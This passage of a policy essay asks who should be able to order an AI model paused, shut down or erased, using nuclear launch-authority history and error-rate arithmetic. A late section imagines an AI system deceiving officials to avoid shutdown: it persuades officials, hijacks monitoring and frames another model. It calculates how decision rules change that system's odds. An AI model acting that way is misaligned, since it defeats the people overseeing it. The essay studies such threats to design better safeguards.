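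With these error rates, both officials should have to agree unless a miss is more than 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm, in which case either should be able to act alone. That threshold also depends heavily on what share of alarms are real. Even if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, requiring both to agree is better when fewer than about one suspected emergency in 190 is real. None of the 147 possible threats that US officers evaluated in 1979 and early 1980 was an attack. Anyone who wants to let a single official stop a model therefore has to show that a reasonable share of AI alarms will be real.

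Congress has to write a rule before it knows what a wrong decision would cost in the next emergency. Letting any two of three officials act is a good compromise because it comes second under either set of costs, close behind the best rule. It also works when one of the three can't be reached. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, taking into account the cost of extra evaluation. For AI, that cost would include hiring engineers who can interpret the evidence for a third official.

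### When both people see the same data

The arithmetic assumes that the two officials make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half the time they see the same data and reach the same judgment, right or wrong. If both must agree, the joint false-alarm rate is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.0025 = 0.02625, more than ten times the 0.0025 for independent mistakes. With the nuclear figures, a second official would cut the expected loss by 45 percent instead of 91 percent. Adding more officials would hardly help, because even if a hundred had to agree, the joint rate could not fall below 0.025 as long as they all saw the same data and reached the same judgment half the time.

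In 1979, several command posts saw the same false attack because they were all using data from NORAD's computers. A different kind of evidence, from the satellites and radars, exposed the error. Petrov had the same problem in 1983, when more satellites of the same type supported a false warning and only the radars contradicted it.

The Commerce Department's order began with a report from Amazon. A second official who read only that report would have added little, far less than an engineer who tested whether smaller models could do the same thing, as Anthropic later did. If an agent escaped, one official could start from the developer's logs and the other from the cloud provider's network records. They should write down their judgments before they talk, because an official who hears a confident colleague first may just agree.

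### One person for a short pause, more for anything longer

A mistaken order to pause a model for an afternoon does much less harm than one to keep it off for a month, and an order to erase its weights could be impossible to reverse. The number of people who must agree can therefore rise with the length and severity of the order.

Suppose a mistaken pause costs 1 for every day it lasts, and a miss costs 100. If one suspected emergency in ten is real, letting either official act alone is the better rule for pauses of up to about 21 days. If only one in a hundred is real, that limit falls to just under two days. Since nobody yet knows how reliable AI alarms will be, the shorter limit is the safer place to start. A graded rule might look like this:

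| Order | Who must agree | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a model or block its new connections | Either of two named officials | 48 hours |
| Extend the pause | Both officials, in separate written findings | 14 days |
| Keep the model off for longer | Both officials and a judge | 30 days at a time |
| Seize the system or erase the weights | Both officials and a judge, before anyone acts | Until a court orders otherwise, though erasure is permanent |

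This gives one official more freedom at the start than a plain concurrence clause would, because a colleague's refusal would not block the pause during the first 48 hours. To stop an official from ordering one pause after another, the rule would need to bar a second pause based on the same evidence. Seizure is at the bottom of the table because it would also give the government a powerful model, which returning the servers might not fully undo. The Kill Switch Act's requirement to preserve a model's weights would help keep most orders reversible.

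#### A nuclear precedent

Nuclear command has long used a similar scale, requiring more people to agree when a wrong decision would do more harm. In 1980, the head of Strategic Air Command could have bomber crews start their engines without asking anyone, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape an attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater thought the commander "must have the authority to take these modest steps". Sending the bombers to attack would have taken many more steps, directed by senior civilian and military leaders.

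They also wanted to keep the officers who judged whether an attack was under way separate from those who would respond to it. Everyone they consulted agreed, although they admitted hardly anyone had formally studied the question. The equivalent for AI would be to have some people decide whether there is an emergency and others choose what to order.

Even the modest steps needed a check. After the June alarms, the Air Force told duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warning with data taken directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. An official who can pause an AI model without anyone else's approval could likewise be required to check a second source of evidence first, which would often be quicker than finding a second official.

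### Objections to a quick pause

#### Hospitals and utilities

The case for letting one official order a pause assumes that a short pause does little harm. That would be false if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. A pause that cut off a drug-dosing system, for example, could kill people, and nobody could reverse that. If a mistaken pause did 50 units of harm instead of 1, failing to order a needed pause would be only twice as harmful, and both officials should have to agree even to the first 48 hours.

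One answer is to keep a register of the critical services that use each model and require both officials to agree before a pause affects any of them. But a company could then protect its model from a quick pause by selling it to one hospital. It would be better for the register to protect the hospital's service rather than the model. A lone official could then pause the model for everyone else, while the hospital kept a restricted version or switched to an older one. Hospitals need a backup anyway, since a model can fail for ordinary technical reasons. If the dangerous agent were running inside the hospital's own system, though, the officials would have to choose between disrupting the service and leaving the agent running.

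#### Too many alarms

Letting either official act alone produces the most false alarms of the four rules. If officials reviewed 50 suspected emergencies a year and five were real, they would order about four mistaken pauses a year under this rule. If both had to agree, they would order about one every nine years. Frequent mistaken pauses might lead companies, the public and the officials themselves to stop taking the orders seriously.

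Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, saw something like this after the 1979 alarm. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him. If repeated false alarms raised each official's miss rate from 10 percent to 30 percent, then with the AI costs, the expected loss when either official can act alone would rise from 0.188 to 0.988. That is still lower than the 1.902 for requiring both to agree when each misses only 10 percent, but the advantage of letting either act would shrink by nearly half.

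Experience with false alarms can also be useful, as Petrov's knowledge of his system's faults helped him doubt it. It is hard to keep officials skeptical without making them slow to believe a real warning, but good records would help. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no count of false messages caused by faulty equipment, and its staff could say only that such messages might happen two or three times a year. An AI emergency office that logged every alarm and later recorded whether it was real could estimate its error rates and adjust its rules accordingly.

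#### Temporary powers that last

An official who can order a two-day pause may start ordering pauses routinely, even without an emergency. Rostoum argues that the June export controls turned a voluntary review of new models into required oversight. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, but companies had learned what could happen if they resisted. Officials could also use the threat of repeated pauses to pressure companies, including to punish a company for its politics.

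An expiry date is a weak protection if the official who wants more time can renew the order alone. Under the graded rule, the second official would have to agree to any extension, and a judge would have to agree to anything beyond 16 days in total. Congress could also make the power itself expire after three years unless members voted to renew it. By then they could see the office's record of false alarms, how often officials had used a pause, and what those officials had found.

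## Which dangers of a lone decision-maker carry over to AI

When we compare decision rules by their error rates, we treat an official's mistakes as random. Critics of sole authority worry more about mistakes with a cause, such as drink, anger or self-interest. In a 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with letting the president alone decide on a nuclear launch. Some of the dangers critics raise matter much less when the power is to shut down an AI model, but AI also adds new dangers.

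### Impulsive or impaired leaders

In the summer of 1974, Richard Nixon was drinking too much as he faced likely impeachment. He told two members of Congress that he could pick up the telephone "and in 25 minutes, millions of people will be dead", according to one of them, Charles Rose. Nichols writes in *The President's Weapon* that Nixon was probably describing the burden of the office rather than making a threat.

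Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's reported response is famous but poorly documented, and accounts differ on what he asked for. Literary Hub's *How We Learned to Start Fearing the Bomb, Again* says he asked the Joint Chiefs only to call him if they received any "unusual orders". Axios' *First look* (2022), which previews a book by the journalist Garrett Graff, says commanders had to check with Schlesinger or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a launch order. The first version is at most a consultation requirement, while the second comes close to requiring concurrence.

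Graff's evidence includes an officer who served in Bavaria and, speaking anonymously almost half a century later, remembered a message that barred any deployment of troops unless Kissinger had co-signed it. One man's paraphrase from memory is thin support for a claim about nuclear orders. The official record is clearer about what happened next. On 9 August 1974, the day Nixon left office, Gerald Ford sent Schlesinger a memorandum putting into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in an emergency, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Ford was renewing formal procedures that dated from Eisenhower's time, whereas any limit on Nixon had depended on officers honoring a private request.

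#### Milley and Pelosi, January 2021

General Mark Milley's case is better documented. On 8 January 2021, two days after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned Milley to ask about the president's ability to launch nuclear weapons. In a memo for Congress, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* (2021), Milley writes that he assured her there was no chance of an illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch. He then met the vice chairman, the watch officer from the Pentagon command center and others to "refresh on these procedures", and told the acting defense secretary about the call.

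Bob Woodward and Robert Costa give a different account in a book that The Japan Times (2021) summarizes. They write that Milley told officers to consult him before acting on a launch order, had each of them agree aloud, and considered their answers "an oath". They also write that he knew he was "pulling a Schlesinger". According to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military*, the book prints what it calls a transcript of the Pelosi call, in which Milley seems to agree with her about the president. Milley's memo mentions neither an oath nor any such agreement.

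*Milley defends calls to China amid concerns about Trump* (Martinez and Seyler, 2021) reports that Milley told senators he had not put himself in the chain of command. *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021) notes that Defense Department guidelines already included the chairman in discussions before a decision to attack. Reminding officers of this would not have changed the formal procedure. Asking them for an oath would have gone further, because it would have made them feel personally bound to Milley. People dispute what Milley asked for and why, but not that the call to China and the nuclear launch meeting took place.

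#### An impaired official with an AI kill switch

The danger that a lone official will act while drunk or furious carries over to AI in a weaker form. A secretary in that state could order a shutdown, and the June letter to Anthropic took effect within hours. But the president could cancel the order the next morning, and most of the damage would be repairable unless something vital had depended on the model. Limiting a lone official's order to 48 hours would therefore remove much of the danger.

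Eight months after Milley's meeting, politicians were still arguing about whether he had reminded his officers of an existing procedure or invented a new one. That dispute is another reason to write any second person's role into the rules in advance.

### Judgment under stress

A sober and well-meaning leader can also choose badly. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) is the most detailed study of how ordinary Americans make such choices. Its team included Slovic and McDermott, whose May 2026 article warned about Trump's psychology, and Daniel Post, who once advised STRATCOM on nuclear strikes.

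The researchers surveyed 2,957 American adults online in September and October 2024. Participants read a mock news article, based on Sagan and Valentino's Iran scenario, about a ground war that the United States would probably win. They could choose between continuing the war and ending it sooner with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The researchers randomly varied the number of US troops who would die if the war went on, from 100 to 40,000, and told some participants nothing about troop deaths. They also varied whether the strike would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million.

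When the article gave no figure for troop deaths, about 14 percent chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 15 percent chose the one that would kill 2 million. With 40,000 troops at risk, support rose to 50 percent for the smaller strike and 36 percent for the larger. Even when only 100 troops were at risk, more than 20 percent chose a nuclear strike.

Personality mattered too. The researchers asked about eight attitudes they associated with wanting to punish people, including support for the death penalty. People who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people who held one or none. Republicans chose the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats, but among the most punitive people in each party the rates were almost identical, at 46.9 and 46.7 percent.

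#### How the list of options changes the choice

The researchers later asked everyone to choose again with both strikes on the list. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. Of those who had earlier preferred to continue the ground war, 169 switched to the smaller strike. One participant who favored the smaller strike called it "kind of like a bargain". Adding the larger strike for people who had already seen the smaller one barely raised total support, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

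Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, ran a survey experiment on nuclear launch decisions. More people declined to launch when their list of options included not launching than when it had only options with different death tolls, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. A president can always decline, but Weiner thinks someone under stress may not consider it.

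These surveys are a poor guide to how often a president would launch. The participants were paid volunteers who had no advisers or responsibility and faced no incoming missiles. Their reasoning also varied widely. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and Peterson (2025) found ten patterns in people's written explanations of their nuclear choices, from saving lives to retaliation. The surveys are much better evidence that the same person's choice can change depending on how the options are presented.

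*The Nuclear Biscuit*, from Princeton's science and security program (SGS), describes how Weiner and Moritz Kütt simulated a crisis in virtual reality to come closer to real conditions. They collected data from September to December 2021 through an experiment and two controlled observations. SGS reports that the results cast doubt on whether any US president would decide rationally with a nuclear strike on the way. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* adds that authoritarian leaders are freer to act on biases such as overconfidence.

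*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* concludes that no single person should hold launch authority. A rough calculation from its figures supports this, but also suggests that a president who appoints like-minded people gives up much of the benefit of a second opinion. One person drawn at random from the most punitive Republicans in the survey would pick the smaller strike 47 percent of the time. If a launch required two such people, choosing independently, both would pick it about 22 percent of the time. If the second person came from the least punitive Democrats instead, that would fall to about 5 percent.

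#### Choosing how to stop a model

Protecting troops and punishing an enemy have little to do with an AI shutdown, but the effect of the list of options probably carries over. An official offered a choice between cutting power to a data center and shutting a model down worldwide might think the worldwide shutdown was moderate, even if closing one customer's account would have been enough. Weiner's remedy would be easy to adopt. Every list should include leaving the model running under closer watch.

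A second official looking at the same list may make the same mistake. Here it would help more to require the first official to explain in writing why a narrower action would not work. That takes a few minutes and forces the official to think of a narrower action.

### Relying on subordinates to refuse

In late 1973, while Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training to launch Minuteman missiles and asked how he could know that an order came from "a sane president". The Air Force pulled Hering, who had flown helicopters in Vietnam and was expecting a promotion, out of training and then moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". It told a board of inquiry that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being," Hering replied. The board ruled against him, and he left the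 Air Force in 1975.

General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had put conditions on whether he would turn his key. Hering denied this and said he would have obeyed with a conflicted conscience. Depending on whose account is right, the Air Force removed either an officer who might have refused an order or one who had only asked a question. Either way, other officers could see that asking had led to his removal.

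Robert Kehler had no better answer at the 2017 hearing, where he could not say what would happen after an officer refused. A former missile-squadron commander told Nichols that the Air Force had taught him he could refuse illegal and immoral orders, "but no one ever told us what immoral means." Literary Hub recounts a related worry that a congressional committee might question a president's fitness but take no action, leaving the generals with a chain of command nobody could trust.

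The danger that those who receive an order cannot resist it mostly does not carry over to AI. Members of a launch crew must choose between obeying in silence and ending their careers, but an AI company can resist far more easily. Anthropic publicly disputed the June order on the evening it arrived, and Legion, the legal technology company, sued the government 11 days later.

For AI, the greater risk is that a company refuses a good order. Colgan and colleagues expect that commercial or legal concerns could make a developer unwilling to act. Written reasons would help here too. Because Lutnick's letter contained none, Anthropic's lawyers had little to assess. With a short statement of the evidence, a company could obey a sound order faster and challenge a bad one more precisely. An engineer who asked Hering's question about a shutdown order could also read that statement.

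### Failing to act

Most critics of sole authority fear a president who launches too readily. With AI, the bigger danger may be that an official does nothing, which could happen in at least three ways.

One danger that carries over is that the decision-maker may be unavailable. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, the president was separated from the military aide who carried the nuclear football. Hospital staff threw away his clothes with the nuclear code card inside, and the FBI later found the card in a trash can, according to Knight-Boyle. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. Neither lapse mattered because no attack came. It seems plausible that small AI incidents will be much more common than missile attacks. If so, an official with AI emergency powers is more likely than a president to be on a plane or in the hospital when an emergency occurs.

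Disbelief is harder to fix, because most alarms will probably be minor. OpenAI's staff had a reasonable explanation for the June alert, and an official with less technical knowledge would find such an explanation even more persuasive.

Commercial pressure could make officials more willing to dismiss evidence that an AI system is out of control. A commerce secretary who has spent months promoting American AI abroad would not want to announce that the leading model was out of control. The company would also be calling to warn of lost revenue and an advantage for China. A president who decides against a nuclear strike faces no comparable lobbying in the minutes available.

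A lone decision-maker may be absent or may not believe there is an emergency. Requiring a second person's agreement makes both problems worse, because either person could then fail to act. It would be better to have a deputy, ideally in another department, who can order a short pause independently. This would fully solve the problem of absence and partly solve the problem of disbelief.

At present, a decision to ignore a warning may leave no record, so Congress could also require written reasons for doing nothing. If a company or the government's own testers reported that a model might have escaped control, the responsible official would have perhaps 12 hours to issue an order or sign a statement explaining why none was needed.

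A serious objection is that an official who has to sign a refusal may order a pause just to avoid blame, which would lead to more needless shutdowns. Limiting the first order to a day or two would reduce the harm. Asking for reasons for a pause as well would reduce the temptation, but probably not eliminate it.

### Using a finding to punish or seize a company

A nuclear strike has few uses in domestic politics, but Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, feared that Nixon might use the military to distract from his political troubles, according to Axios. The power to declare an AI emergency could tempt a president to misuse it in many more ways. The declaration could take a rival's product off the market, punish a company that had criticized the president, or serve as a pretext for seizing a valuable model.

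In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) gives reasons to expect presidential emergency powers to grow. Some of these powers come from the Constitution and others from laws passed by Congress, and courts usually defer to the president on both kinds. He argues that these powers were limited in the past because emergencies were rare and temporary. AI could change this by giving foreign attackers a constant supply of new weapons, so that the threat never clearly passes.

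In an October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack the power grid or the banks. Within hours, the president invokes several emergency laws, and the government starts monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The attack may be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place for the next crisis. Congress reacts too slowly to prevent this, and secrecy hides the details from everyone else. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 national emergencies still in force at the time of the lecture.

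One of his examples closely resembles an AI shutdown. In March 1933, Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under the Trading with the Enemy Act, whose title suggests a very different purpose. Lutnick similarly stretched an old law to fit a new problem when he used export controls to take two models offline.

Courts have sometimes resisted, as Rozenshtein acknowledges. The best-known exception he cites, *Youngstown*, is also the most relevant to AI companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no power to do so. The precedent should make an outright seizure of an AI company harder to defend. It gives much less protection against a shutdown under a law written for that purpose, because Truman lost largely because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

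The danger therefore carries over to AI, where it is greater than in the nuclear case. Requiring a second person's consent helps only if the president cannot dismiss that person for refusing. Written reasons are more useful because a judge can compare them with the evidence and with how the government treated other companies. A time limit also helps, because an official acting in bad faith would have to defend the same weak reasons again within days.

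### When the AI system misleads the official

Faulty equipment has produced false nuclear warnings by accident, but an AI system might produce errors deliberately to fool people. Colgan and colleagues point out that it could simultaneously try to make a developer unwilling to act, hijack monitoring, and keep officials from agreeing that control has been lost.

AI might also mislead an official without any system intending to. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI can amplify leaders' blind spots and flood them with information during a crisis. They are writing about nuclear decisions, but an official using an AI assistant to summarize thousands of log entries would face the same problem. Rozenshtein goes further and expects that the president's AI systems may soon help determine what counts as an emergency.

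Requiring officials to concur before shutting down an AI system could help a deceptive system avoid shutdown. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of talking any one official out of a shutdown, independently of the others. It would succeed 20 percent of the time against a lone official, and 36 percent of the time if two officials had to agree, because persuading either one would be enough. If either official could order the shutdown alone, the system would have to persuade both, and would succeed only 4 percent of the time. Under a concurrence rule, its chances might be higher than 36 percent, because it could concentrate on whichever official was easier to persuade.

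A system might also trick an official into shutting down another model by making that model seem dangerous, and the target could be one that investigators were using to track the system. Hugging Face relied on AI to reconstruct the July attack, so losing such a tool during an incident would hinder the investigation. If either official could order a shutdown, the system would need to fool only one. The same 48-hour limit would contain the damage.

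The second official would be useful here only if they had evidence that the suspect system could not have influenced. Neither official should use that system, or a closely related one, to prepare the briefing. A government that had bought the same model for all its departments might find this difficult to arrange at short notice.

### Committees fail too

Defenders of a single decision-maker can reply that groups have their own failings. Nichols argues that when time is short, "groupthink can be as dangerous as the frenzied judgment of one person". He wants Congress involved in any decision to strike first, but would leave retaliation to the president alone.

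Nichols's essay contains an example of groupthink, though it cites no study of it. In late 1960, military planners produced the first coordinated US plan for nuclear war. It would have killed at least 400 million people and struck China even if China had taken no part in the war. At a briefing, someone asked whether the planners could leave China out in that case. General Thomas Power said they could, but he hoped nobody would think of it "because it would really screw up the plan", and the plan for 1961 still included China. John Rubel, a defense official, later wrote that during the briefing he had felt as if he were watching Nazi officials coordinate mass extermination.

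Delay and shared blame both occurred in 2026. Different groups at OpenAI handled the warnings of May, June and early July separately, and Jeffrey Kessler referred Congress to another office for the analysis behind Lutnick's letter.

These are good reasons not to give the decision to a large committee, but weaker reasons not to give it to two named officials who record their judgments separately. Nobody at OpenAI had the job of putting the warnings together, and the officers at the 1960 briefing heard a finished plan in front of a general who did not want to change it. Still, two officials who work together for years may come to think alike, and a written record might not show it.

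The table matches each danger with the safeguard that seems to answer it best.

| Danger | Nuclear evidence | Does it carry over to AI? | Best safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse or impairment | Nixon's drinking in 1974; Schlesinger's instruction is poorly documented | Partly, since most shutdowns are reversible | Time limit, with a second person for extensions |
| Poor judgment under stress | Adding a smaller strike to the list raised support from 27.6 to 40 percent | Yes, through the choice of options | Reasons given in writing |
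| Reliance on subordinates' refusal | Hering lost his career after asking about a president's sanity | Mostly not, since companies can refuse or sue | Reasons given in writing |
| Failure to act | Reagan lost his code card in 1981, without consequences | Yes, and it matters more | A deputy able to act |
| Self-interested use | Fears that Nixon would use the military as a distraction | Yes, in a stronger form | Reasons given in writing and a time limit |
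| Deception by the system | False warnings, but none from a system trying to deceive | Yes, in a much more serious form | A deputy able to act, then a second person with separate evidence |
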